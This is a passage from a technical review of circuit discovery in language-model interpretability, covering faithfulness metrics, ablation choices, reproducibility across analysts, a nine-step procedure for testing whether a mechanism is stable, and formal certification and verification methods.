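A circuit found on a paraphrase can explain a model's answer to the original prompt better than the circuit found on the original itself. Wu and Barez (2026) noticed this in *Query Circuits*, which looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. EAP-IG failed to find a faithful circuit in GPT-2 small for one IOI prompt, but when they ran it on other IOI prompts, several of the resulting circuits were small and worked well on the first prompt.

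They turned this into a method:

1. Write nine paraphrases of the question.
2. Score the edges with EAP-IG on each of the ten versions separately.
3. Build a circuit of a fixed size from each set of scores.
4. Run all ten circuits on the original question and keep the best.

They compared circuits with a score that is 1 when the circuit's result equals the full model's, and falls to 0 when the circuit's error is at least as large as the change in the model's result from corrupting the prompt. On MMLU questions in the instruction-trained Llama model, the best of ten circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the model's edges) scored 0.6 on average. Circuits from the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges (52%) to do as well. Averaging the scores over all ten versions was no better than using the original question.

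If a circuit found on a paraphrase works on the original prompt, the original's circuit failed because EAP-IG chose the wrong edges, so the failure doesn't show that the model handles the two prompts differently. Wu and Barez compare this selection to a lottery because the scores only roughly separate important edges from trivial ones, and small differences near the cut-off decide whether the selected edges work together. Two wordings can therefore yield different circuits by chance.

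Picking the best of ten also makes a good score by chance more likely. The score for one question depends on a single number, and a circuit can come close to that number without reproducing the model's computation. In one of two tests for this, Wu and Barez took one randomly chosen IOI prompt and compared 500-edge circuits from the prompt, its "paraphrases" and the task as a whole. All of the circuits shared 66 edges, while two random sets of that size would share only about eight.

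They also took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender stereotype, and removed gender-related features found in the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring circuits for each prompt. The probability gap between "he" and "she" averaged 0.542 before removal. Removing the highest-scoring circuits' features reduced it by 0.063, or about 12%, and removing the lowest-scoring circuits' features reduced it by 0.011. The higher-scoring circuits therefore identified more influential features, but most of the gap remained after those features were removed.

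For IOI, the "paraphrases" were nine other prompts with different names, picked at random from the data set, so the result shows that circuits transfer between prompts of the same task. The MMLU questions are a better test of rewording, because GPT-4o rewrote each one.

### How the ablation changes the test

A circuit's faithfulness also depends on how researchers switch off the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices that define this ablation. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all six choices the same way. The table shows how three of those studies tested their circuits. The third study is Heimersheim and Janiak's (2023), which covers a circuit for completing Python documentation.

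| | Wang and colleagues (IOI) | Conmy and colleagues (ACDC) | Heimersheim and Janiak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the graph | Heads | Heads and MLP blocks | Heads |
| What the researchers replace | Whole components | Single edges | Whole components |
| Replacement value | Average | Value from the corrupted prompt | Value from the clean prompt |
| Token positions | Specified positions | All | All |
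| Prompt they run | Clean | Clean | Corrupted |
| Where they replace values | Outside the circuit | Outside the circuit | Inside the circuit |

These choices change what a circuit must do to pass. In the last column's test, clean information travels along every connection out of the circuit's heads, as in source-level evaluation. In the ACDC column's test, it travels only along the circuit's own edges. A circuit missing a vital edge could therefore pass the first test and fail the second, as Makou and colleagues' universal core did.

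The replacement value matters for a similar reason. Replacing activations with their average over IOI prompts preserves the information that a name comes next. Setting them to zero removes that information, so the circuit has to supply it. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. They found that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation often gave significantly different scores for the IOI circuit. Results were similar for the Python circuit and a circuit for recalling facts about athletes.

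When Méloux and colleagues replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts on the greater-than task, EAP-IG produced a circuit of 16 edges with an error of 0.20. When they instead used averages computed separately for each token position, it produced a circuit of 33 edges with an error of 0.41. The replacement values also affected which edges EAP-IG chose, so the two errors come from different circuits as well as different tests.

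### Dividing by a small effect

A circuit can be faithful on average and have terrible scores on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that the worst of these scores come mostly from the arithmetic. Faithfulness divides the circuit's effect on the output metric by the full model's, so if the model's effect is close to zero, even a modest error becomes an enormous ratio. In this invented example, unfaithfulness is the distance between faithfulness and 1:

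| | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Difference | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a strong effect | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Prompt with a weak effect | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 20 |

The circuit is further from the model on the first prompt but gets a score 25 times better. Wu and colleagues found this pattern in subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and in their other two tasks. Unfaithfulness tended to be worse on prompts where the model's effect was small, even though the difference before division tended to be larger on prompts with a large effect. On one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 when they allowed a larger circuit.

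The extreme values remained when Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for every prompt, so averaging the edge scores over prompts was not the main cause.

They describe this variation as largely benign, but their explanation gives some reason for concern. When the model's effect is weak, the highest-scoring edges lose more of their influence than the rest, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of the influence that produces the answer.

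When both the effect and the margin are small, a difference of 0.20 can reverse the model's choice. Wu and Barez measured the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the other three. On one MMLU question, this value was −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 for the full model when the question was corrupted, and +0.10 for a circuit of 5,000 edges. The usual faithfulness score is 0.26/0.12, or about 2.2. That is hard to interpret, but it did reflect a real disagreement, because the circuit favoured the correct option and the model did not.

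Wu and Barez's own score gives this circuit 0, because the circuit missed by 0.14 and the corruption changed the model's result by only 0.12. Keeping the score between 0 and 1 prevents a few prompts from dominating an average. But the score still divides by the same small change, so a tiny error on a prompt where the model is nearly undecided can also score 0. Reporting the undivided difference alongside either score would avoid this problem.

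### Varying seven choices together

Ajay Pravin Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity*, a single-author preprint from August 2026, combines many of these choices in one experiment. It tests whether two competent analysts studying the same model with the same software would report the same findings. Mahale searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small while varying the discovery objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the random sample of prompts. He took every option from a published implementation and registered the plan before the main run.

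One of the seven discovery objectives crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that passed the threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the task depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The most common statements were "early layers, distributed", for 41.1% of the circuits, and "late layers, sparse", for 28.5%. Two circuits picked at random had different statements 73.2% of the time.

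Wording contributed very little to this. Holding the prompt variant fixed lowered the rate only to 72.3%, although there were just two variants. Holding the evaluation metric fixed lowered it to 59.4%, the largest reduction from any single choice.

The median overlap (Jaccard index) between two circuits was 4%, but this mainly reflects the spread of circuit sizes, so it is not strong evidence that the circuits are unrelated. Sizes ranged from 10 edges (2,492 circuits) to 10,000 edges (2,067 circuits). A circuit of 10 edges that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has a Jaccard index of 0.001. Given the sizes Mahale reports, 47% of all pairs could not have exceeded 4% even if the larger circuit contained the whole of the smaller one.

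Differences in circuit size also inflate the disagreement between statements. If statements mention only layers, they disagree for 57.3% of circuit pairs, but this falls to 27.1% when both circuits are the same size. The rate is higher for random circuits of matching size, so the discovered circuits carry some information.

Even the 27.1% averages two very different situations. All circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the same statement, probably because circuits that large include almost every component. Pairs of 10-edge circuits led to different statements 45% of the time, and they account for nearly 90% of all disagreements between circuits of the same size. The main question is then whether an analyst would report a circuit with 10 edges.

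### Whether the circuits are functionally unrelated

Mahale also compared the circuits' answers, to find out whether they were interchangeable in the way that Makou and colleagues had found. Two circuits agreed on whether a prompt came out right or wrong 60.3% of the time. He then computed Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

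A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.015, and Mahale concludes from this that the circuits are functionally uncorrelated and so cannot be versions of one mechanism.

The smallest circuits have a low kappa simply because they perform near chance, with about 51% accuracy on a choice between two names. Two circuits that both perform at chance will have a kappa near zero, which shows only that neither does the task. An analyst who checked accuracy would reject both. They may have stayed in the pool because the threshold depended on the metric. Under comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, all but 13 of the 3,960 combinations passed, and these made up 52% of the final pool. Removing ten edges can do considerable damage even if those ten edges can't solve the task alone.

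The largest circuits were about 95% accurate, but kappa was still below 0.05. At that accuracy, kappa depends entirely on whether the circuits make their few errors on the same prompts. Suppose two circuits each get 95 of 100 prompts right and never fail on the same one. They are both right on 90 prompts, yet kappa is slightly negative. Failing on different prompts is a real difference in behaviour, and it fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that IOI circuits reproduce few of the full model's errors. But it does not make the circuits unrelated, since they still give the same correct answer to most prompts.

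The comparison itself may also be flawed. The random seed determined which prompts each run used, and Mahale does not state whether he scored all the circuits on the same prompts. If he compared the first prompt in one sample with the first prompt in another, kappa would be close to zero whatever the circuits did. That would also explain why kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size while accuracy rose from 51% to 95%.

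The experiment therefore doesn't refute the view that different circuits can perform the same computation. For the four larger models, Makou and colleagues required each circuit to keep at least 80% of its model's accuracy, and many of Mahale's circuits would have failed that test. Repeating his analysis with only accurate circuits and a shared set of prompts would be a much fairer comparison.

### Circuits in regulatory documents

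Mahale chose his statements with the European Union's AI Act in mind. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documentation that covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. The passages he quotes do not require providers to describe a system's logic with circuits. But if a provider files a circuit as evidence, a second analyst should be able to reach a compatible conclusion.

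He proposes that providers list every setting a competent analyst could defend, run them all, and file a statement only if a large enough share of the resulting circuits support it. At the loosest tolerance he considered, the required share is 80%. None of his six types of statement passed. The closest, a two-way statement for affected people about which part of the input mattered most, reached 72.9%.

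The proposal spares a regulator from deciding which settings are correct, but agreement between settings is a poor measure of accuracy. A provider could pass by making the statement vaguer or by listing only settings that agree. Circuits can also be stable and wrong. When Méloux and colleagues used large amounts of random noise as the ablation, the circuits became more consistent but performed poorly. A workable rule would have to test each circuit's performance before counting it, which Mahale's threshold did not do reliably.

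Results from one 2019 model on one simple task can't establish how often statements about a commercial system would change. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when he released the preprint. His results do show that an analyst could follow published practice at every step and attribute the same behaviour to either early or late layers. A regulator who receives a single circuit, with no account of the alternatives, can't tell whether another analyst would have reported the opposite.

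## How to test whether a proposed mechanism is stable

The nine steps below are for a researcher who has found a circuit on one kind of prompt and wants to know whether the model uses the same mechanism on another. The steps are meant to separate the effect of the new wording from variation due to sampling and settings.

### 1. State the claim

A testable claim specifies the model, the parts responsible for the behaviour (components, edges or signals), the inputs it covers, and a result that would refute it. For example, in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) claim that 18 neurons and one attention head account for most of Pythia-1B's subject-verb agreement behaviour, such as continuing "The key to the cabinet" with "is". They found these parts using only sentences with a prepositional phrase after the subject, then tested them on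 sentences with relative clauses, sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and text from Wikipedia. Any of these tests could have shown that the circuit was specific to one construction, but the researchers report that it generalised.

The claim should also specify the model version. Early in Pythia-1B's training, two heads carried the subject's grammatical number to the verb, and later a different head did. The model's accuracy was 99.0% after 2,000 training steps and 94.8% at the end, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the switch.

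A common mistake is to make a claim too vague for a test to disprove. "Head 9.9 takes part in IOI" is true for both name orders, even though the head receives different signals in each. A stricter claim would include which signal the head receives and a prediction that the circuit keeps at least 90% of the model's margin when the names are in the other order.

### 2. Change the input by degrees

Researchers should start with changes that are unlikely to matter and make one change at a time. For IOI, the series could look like this:

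| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to |
| New sample, new names | When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to |
| Paraphrase | After Mary and John arrived at the store, John handed a drink to |
| Reversed name order | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to |
| Added clause | When Mary and John went to the store, which had just opened, John gave a drink to |

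The task has to stay the same throughout. An added clause that mentions Mary again, as in DoubleIO prompts, would remove the cue that only one name repeats. The corrupted prompts also need to be made by the same rule in every condition, because a different corruption can change the circuit by itself.

The next check is whether the model can do every version of the task. Makou and colleagues tried a variant of their copying task that put the target before the repeated words instead of after them. The model got every prompt wrong, so there was no behaviour to find a circuit for.

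The scoring method also affects the result. Early in training, Yao and colleagues' models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, so scoring each sentence separately would have given an accuracy of about 50%. The researchers instead counted a pair as correct only if the model got both the singular and the plural version right, which gave less than 2%. They also recorded the margin, which shows for which prompts a tiny internal change could reverse the answer.

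### 3. Repeat discovery within one condition

The researcher now draws several independent samples of prompts from each condition and finds a circuit for each sample, using the same settings and sample size. The average overlap between circuits from the same condition is the ceiling on the overlap the researcher can expect between circuits from different conditions.

Two samples give only one overlap figure, which isn't enough to show how much the overlap varies. Makou and colleagues used three samples per condition, and estimated that researchers need two to five to reliably detect differences as small as theirs. This can take a lot of compute, as their extractions took about 736 GPU hours.

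Repeating the analysis on several samples also shows which edges to trust. Of the edges that Makou and colleagues found in only one condition, about 1% appeared in all three samples from that condition. Among the edges they found in every condition, the share was 57% to 82%. With only one circuit per condition, a researcher would probably have mistaken many sampling accidents for edges specific to rare or common words.

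The prompts used to discover a circuit should not also be used to choose the settings or measure the circuit's accuracy. Makou and colleagues split their prompts, using 70% for discovery, 15% to choose the settings and 15% to measure accuracy.

### 4. Compare the overlap with the ceiling and with chance

Suppose two circuits have *m* and *n* edges, in a model with *E* edges. If both were random selections, they would share about *s* = *mn*/*E* edges, which gives

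chance overlap ≈ *s* / (*m* + *n* − *s*)

Two randomly chosen circuits of 400 edges in GPT-2 small would share about 5 edges (*s*), a Jaccard overlap of 0.006. Almost any two circuits for English text will exceed this. A stricter baseline is the overlap with a circuit found by the same method for an unrelated task.

A difference in size between two circuits also limits their Jaccard index, so researchers should compare circuits of equal size or report what share of each circuit appears in the other.

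Pooling results from several models can create patterns that don't exist in any one of them. Across Makou and colleagues' five models, circuits that contained a larger share of their model's edges also had a larger share of edges common to all conditions, with a correlation of 0.96. Within individual models, the correlation averaged 0.01.

### 5. Run every circuit on every condition

Testing each condition's circuit on all five conditions gives 25 results, five for circuits on their own condition and 20 for transfers. Each test should keep only the circuit's own edges, because restoring all of its components' outputs can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect.

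Researchers need to compare the results with those of the full model, an empty circuit, and random circuits of the same size. In their study of animacy, Punzo and colleagues found the smallest circuit in each model that reached 85% faithfulness. Random circuits of that size scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower, so they recovered essentially nothing. Researchers need the empty circuit to interpret a negative margin after transfer.

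Two circuits can be equally accurate but get different prompts right, so Makou and colleagues compared circuits prompt by prompt. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts, and pairs from different frequency bands agreed slightly more often than pairs from the same band.

A small test can also miss a real difference. Depending on the model, Makou and colleagues' test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band. A study that finds no difference should report the smallest difference it could have detected.

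### 6. Test the edges that differ and swap internal states

If the overlap between conditions is below the ceiling, the researcher next tests what the differing edges do. The researcher adds them to the shared edges, preferably using only edges that recurred across the samples in step 3, and calculates the transfer efficiency (the accuracy gain in other conditions divided by the gain in the condition where the edges were found). Removing the same edges from the full model tests whether the model needs them, although backup components can hide the damage.

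Swapping internal states tests whether components carry information in the same form. Yao and colleagues measured this within a pair of sentences. Let *G* be the margin for "is" over "are" on the singular sentence and *G*′ the same margin on the plural one. They then ran the singular sentence with a component's activation taken from the plural sentence, which gives a margin of *G*ₛ. Its sufficiency is

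(*G* − *G*ₛ) / (*G* − *G*′)

Suppose the margins are +3 and −3, and a swap brings the first down to −1.8. The sufficiency is then 4.8/6 = 0.8. To test stability, a researcher could repeat the swap with a plural sentence from a different template. A similar sufficiency would suggest that the component represents number the same way in both templates.

Swapping activations in a late layer may only transfer an answer the model has already computed, so the researcher should repeat the swap across layers, matching token positions by their role in the sentence, such as the subject.

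Two prompts can also use the same neurons but send their output through different heads. Yao and colleagues tested for this by changing a neuron's activation and measuring the effect on the answer. They then repeated the change while holding one head's output fixed. Any effect that disappeared had travelled through that head.

### 7. Include a case known to use two mechanisms

Makou and colleagues also ran their test on a task with two rules, because a test that never detects two mechanisms can't support the conclusion that there is only one. They set the criteria for success in advance.

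The known case used as a control should be about as hard to detect as the suspected one. If the question is whether changing the order of two names sends different signals through the same attention heads, a good control would be a small model trained to use the same heads in two ways.

A negative control is easy to run. The researcher randomly splits the prompts from one template into two halves, then runs the whole analysis as if each half came from a different template. Any difference found between the halves is a false alarm.

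### 8. Vary the settings

The researcher should at least repeat the main comparison with a second discovery method, a second ablation, and circuits about half and twice the original size. Every circuit must still be able to do the task.

Researchers should use the same settings for all conditions, because tuning each condition separately may hide a difference between them or create one. Makou and colleagues chose their pruning threshold on prompts that mixed all the frequency bands, then used it in every condition. Switching to the next threshold up or down changed the circuits' size by a factor of two to three, but transfer efficiency by at most 5.5 percentage points.

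Finding a significant effect with one ablation but not with another does not establish that the ablations disagree. On subject–verb agreement, circuits for Pythia-410M had a significant advantage of 0.019 on their own band when corrupted values replaced the other edges, and a non-significant advantage of 0.002 when zeros did. But Makou and colleagues compared the two advantages directly and found no significant difference (p = 0.22).

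### 9. Report the spread as well as the mean

An average accuracy of 90% can mean that a circuit gets nine in ten prompts right in every template, or that it gets every prompt right in nine templates and none in the tenth. Reporting accuracy for each template shows which is the case. A good summary of faithfulness includes the median, the worst tenth of prompts and the difference in margin before it is divided by the model's own effect, because the ratio can become enormous when that effect is small, as Wu and colleagues found.

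The number of templates also limits what the study can show about wording. A thousand prompts from three templates contain many combinations of names but only three wordings, so a margin of error calculated from all thousand would be misleadingly narrow. Testing the circuit on a few templates held back until the end gives a fairer estimate of how it will do on new ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher compares circuits from two templates, A and B, in GPT-2 small. All the numbers here are invented. Each circuit has 400 edges. Two circuits from the same template share 300 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.60), and two from different templates share about 207 (an index of 0.35). By chance, two circuits would share about 5 edges.

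The change of template therefore reduces the overlap by more than a change of sample does, but a large common core remains. Whether the mechanism differs depends on what the other edges do. The researcher starts with the shared edges, adds the edges specific to A, and might get either of these results:

| | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared edges only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| With A's edges, first possible result | 0.90 | 0.87 |
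| With A's edges, second possible result | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| With the same number of random edges | 0.61 | 0.61 |

In the first result, A's edges add 0.30 on A and 0.27 on B, a transfer efficiency of 90%. The computation therefore looks shared, and the discovery method probably chose among interchangeable edges. In the second result, A's edges add only 0.03 on B, a transfer efficiency of 10%, so part of the computation looks specific to A.

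With 200 test prompts, an accuracy of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.07. That is small enough to distinguish a gain of 0.27 from one of 0.03, but not to distinguish a gain of 0.03 from no gain.

The second result would mean much less if the shared edges already scored 0.95 on B, because there would be little room to improve. The researcher should also add B's edges and test them on A. If B's edges help on both templates, B's circuit may simply be more complete. The first result needs a further check, because two mechanisms could both raise accuracy on ordinary prompts. Swapping states and testing prompts on which the mechanisms would give different answers can help distinguish them.

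### Sun's definition of circuit stability

The procedure above leaves a lot to judgement, and three recent works replace parts of it with formal definitions or guarantees. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines stability without deciding which edges belong to a circuit. He gives every edge a score, which is the average change in the model's performance when that edge is ablated, and calls the full list of scores a soft circuit. The definition then works as follows:

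1. Divide the task into subtasks, such as addition problems grouped by number of digits.
2. Compute a soft circuit for each subtask.
3. Draw two subtasks at random, in proportion to how common they are, and measure the similarity of their soft circuits. Sun uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the edges in the same order.
4. Average this over all draws. If there are several ways to divide the task, take the lowest average.

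A model is ε-circuit stable if the result exceeds ε. Two individual soft circuits are α-equivalent if their similarity is at least α.

Sun's first case study was addition in Gemma 2 2B, split into 64 subtasks by the lengths of the two numbers, from one to eight digits each. At α = 0.6 the soft circuits formed about five groups. Problems with the longer number first were in a different group from problems with the longer number second, although the order makes no difference to the sum. Accuracy also differed, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Sun suggests that unstable circuits may cause failures to generalise. Low accuracy could also make circuits look unstable, because when a model rarely gets the answer right, ablating an edge can't lower performance much, so the scores may be noisier and correlate less.

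The second study used phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, on expressions such as "not (True)". When the only operator was "not", adding parentheses never changed the right answer, but it changed the soft circuits and lowered accuracy by 40%. When expressions also contained "and", the circuits again differed with parentheses, but accuracy didn't drop. Sun regards this second difference as appropriate because parentheses can now change the answer. For example, "not (True and False)" is true, while "(not True) and False" is false. Researchers therefore need to judge which inputs should be treated the same before they can use a stability score to tell whether a difference in circuits is a failure or a success.

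In the third study, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B judged whether statements about sport were plausible. Letting the models reason step by step made their soft circuits more stable. But Sun divided the statements into five groups at random, and he acknowledges that this in effect measures variation between samples. Written reasoning therefore raised the ceiling from step 3, but the study did not test whether the circuits remained stable when the wording changed.

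The definition also gives little weight to rare inputs. Suppose 95% of prompts share one soft circuit, and the other 5%, which use an unusual wording, share another that has zero correlation with the first. Two random prompts have a correlation of 1 if they come from the same group and 0 otherwise, so the model scores 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The rank correlation also counts every edge equally. Gemma 2 2B has more than 79,000 edges, and Sun kept 200 when he built ordinary circuits, so the score depends mostly on the order of edges outside the circuit. Sun accepts that different soft circuits may carry out the same algorithm, and prefers to count such duplication against the model.

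### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against limited changes to the set of prompts used for discovery. Their method works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt at random with probability *p*.
2. Run the algorithm on the remaining prompts, and repeat both steps 1,000 times.
3. Include an edge if it appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, and exclude it if it is absent from more than that share. Leave any other edge undecided, and out of the circuit.

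The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone replaces *r* of the prompts. With probability *p*ʳ, the random deletion removes all *r* of them, and then the algorithm sees exactly what it would have seen before. The replacement can therefore lower the share of runs that include an edge by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. An edge that began above τ still appears in most runs as long as τ − (1 − *p*ʳ) is at least 0.5. The largest number of changes that satisfies this is

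*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down

For IOI, Anani and colleagues used *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.90, which gives *r* = 9. The same *r* applies to adding or removing prompts.

According to the theorem, an edge's status stays the same after such changes, but the proof shows only that the edge keeps its majority. After nine changes, its share could fall from 0.90 to 0.53. A researcher who repeated the whole procedure would then find the edge below the threshold and leave it undecided, so the certified circuit could change.

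Anani and colleagues tested the method on three image classifiers (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16) and one language model, GPT-2 small. On ordinary IOI prompts, certified circuits answered perfectly with 12.9% of the edges, while EAP-IG alone needed 30%. They then added clauses such as "While Nicholas looked around the school, Jennifer talked about the snack". Of the certified circuits found on ordinary prompts, the one that performed best on these new prompts used 48.7% of the edges.

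On a harder set of prompts with added clauses, the full model got 79% right and the certified circuit got 91%, so the circuit can't be reproducing all of the model's errors. The published IOI circuit did something similar on DoubleIO prompts. In the published examples, the added clauses repeat both names, so they change the usual cue as well as the wording. The scores may be somewhat optimistic, because Anani and colleagues chose the settings that did best on each set of test prompts.

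The guarantee covers at most nine changes, but rewriting all 100 discovery prompts in a new template makes 100. Raising the deletion rate to *p* = 0.99 raises the limit to between 42 and 59. At that rate, however, each run keeps an average of one prompt out of 100, and about 37% of runs keep none, so the result also depends on how the method handles an empty set.

A certificate doesn't show that the circuit is correct, either, because an algorithm that ignored the prompts and always returned the same edges would get one at any deletion rate.

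### Verifying a fixed circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the circuit instead of the data. They prove that a given circuit stays close to the full network for every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tried. If *f*(*z*) is the network's output and *c*(*z*) the circuit's, the condition is

‖*c*(*z*) − *f*(*z*)‖ ≤ δ for every *z* within a distance ε of the original inputs

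To check that a circuit stays close to the full network across a region of inputs, researchers join the two into one larger network with a shared input. They then run a verifier, software that can prove that no input in the region breaks this condition. They remove components one at a time and restore any component whose removal makes the proof fail. A second version of the guarantee covers ablation by requiring the circuit to stay close to the network when the removed components are set to any values they could take on inputs in a region, not only to zero or their averages.

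They tested this on small image networks for four data sets, including handwritten digits and traffic signs. Circuits found in the usual way, by checking sampled inputs, met the first condition in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The verified circuits always met it and were slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 for digits. They also took much longer to find. A circuit for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

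Hadad and colleagues did not test language models, and they acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art networks. Faster verifiers would not fully solve the problem for changes in wording, because words don't vary continuously as pixel brightness does. "Mary" and "John" have separate encodings, and a region large enough to contain both would also contain a vast number of inputs that correspond to no text. A proof over that region would be much harder to obtain, and most of it would concern inputs the model never receives.

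The guarantee also does not ensure that the circuit is unique. In an example from the paper, a network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and its output always equals *x*₂. One node copies *x*₂ and is a circuit by itself. Two other nodes compute *x*₁ and (*x*₁ XOR *x*₂), and the XOR of those two values is also *x*₂, so they form a second circuit. Both circuits match the network on every possible input, neither contains an unnecessary part, and they share no nodes.

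### What each pattern of results permits

Unless stated otherwise, the table covers cases where the task is the same in both conditions and the full model can do it in both.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The full model fails on the changed prompts | The behaviour is unstable. Comparing circuits may help to explain the failure, but transfer can't show a shared way of succeeding. |
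| Overlap between conditions is as high as within one | There is no sign that the change affects which edges the method selects. The signals along those edges may still differ. |
| Overlap is lower, but circuits transfer in both directions and the differing edges help both conditions | The circuits are interchangeable for this task on these prompts. They may still differ on others. |
| Overlap is lower, circuits do no better than an empty one after transfer, and the differing edges help only their own condition | At least part of the mechanism differs between conditions. |
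| Circuits transfer in one direction only | One circuit may be more complete, or one condition may need an extra step. Repeat with circuits of equal size. |
| Whole components transfer, but swapped signals give the wrong answer | The components are shared and the signals differ. Prompts on which one procedure and two procedures predict different answers can help to decide between them. |
| The circuit does better than the full model | The circuit can do the task, but it does not fully explain how the model handles these prompts. |
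| The known two-mechanism case goes undetected | A finding of no difference is uninformative. |
| The result reverses under another reasonable setting | The evidence does not settle whether the mechanism is stable. Report the results for every setting. |
| An edge has a certificate for *r* changes | Most runs of the discovery algorithm would still include the edge after up to *r* changes to the prompts. A wholly new template is outside the guarantee. |
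| A verifier proves that the circuit matches the network in a region | That circuit is faithful throughout the region. Another circuit may be too. |
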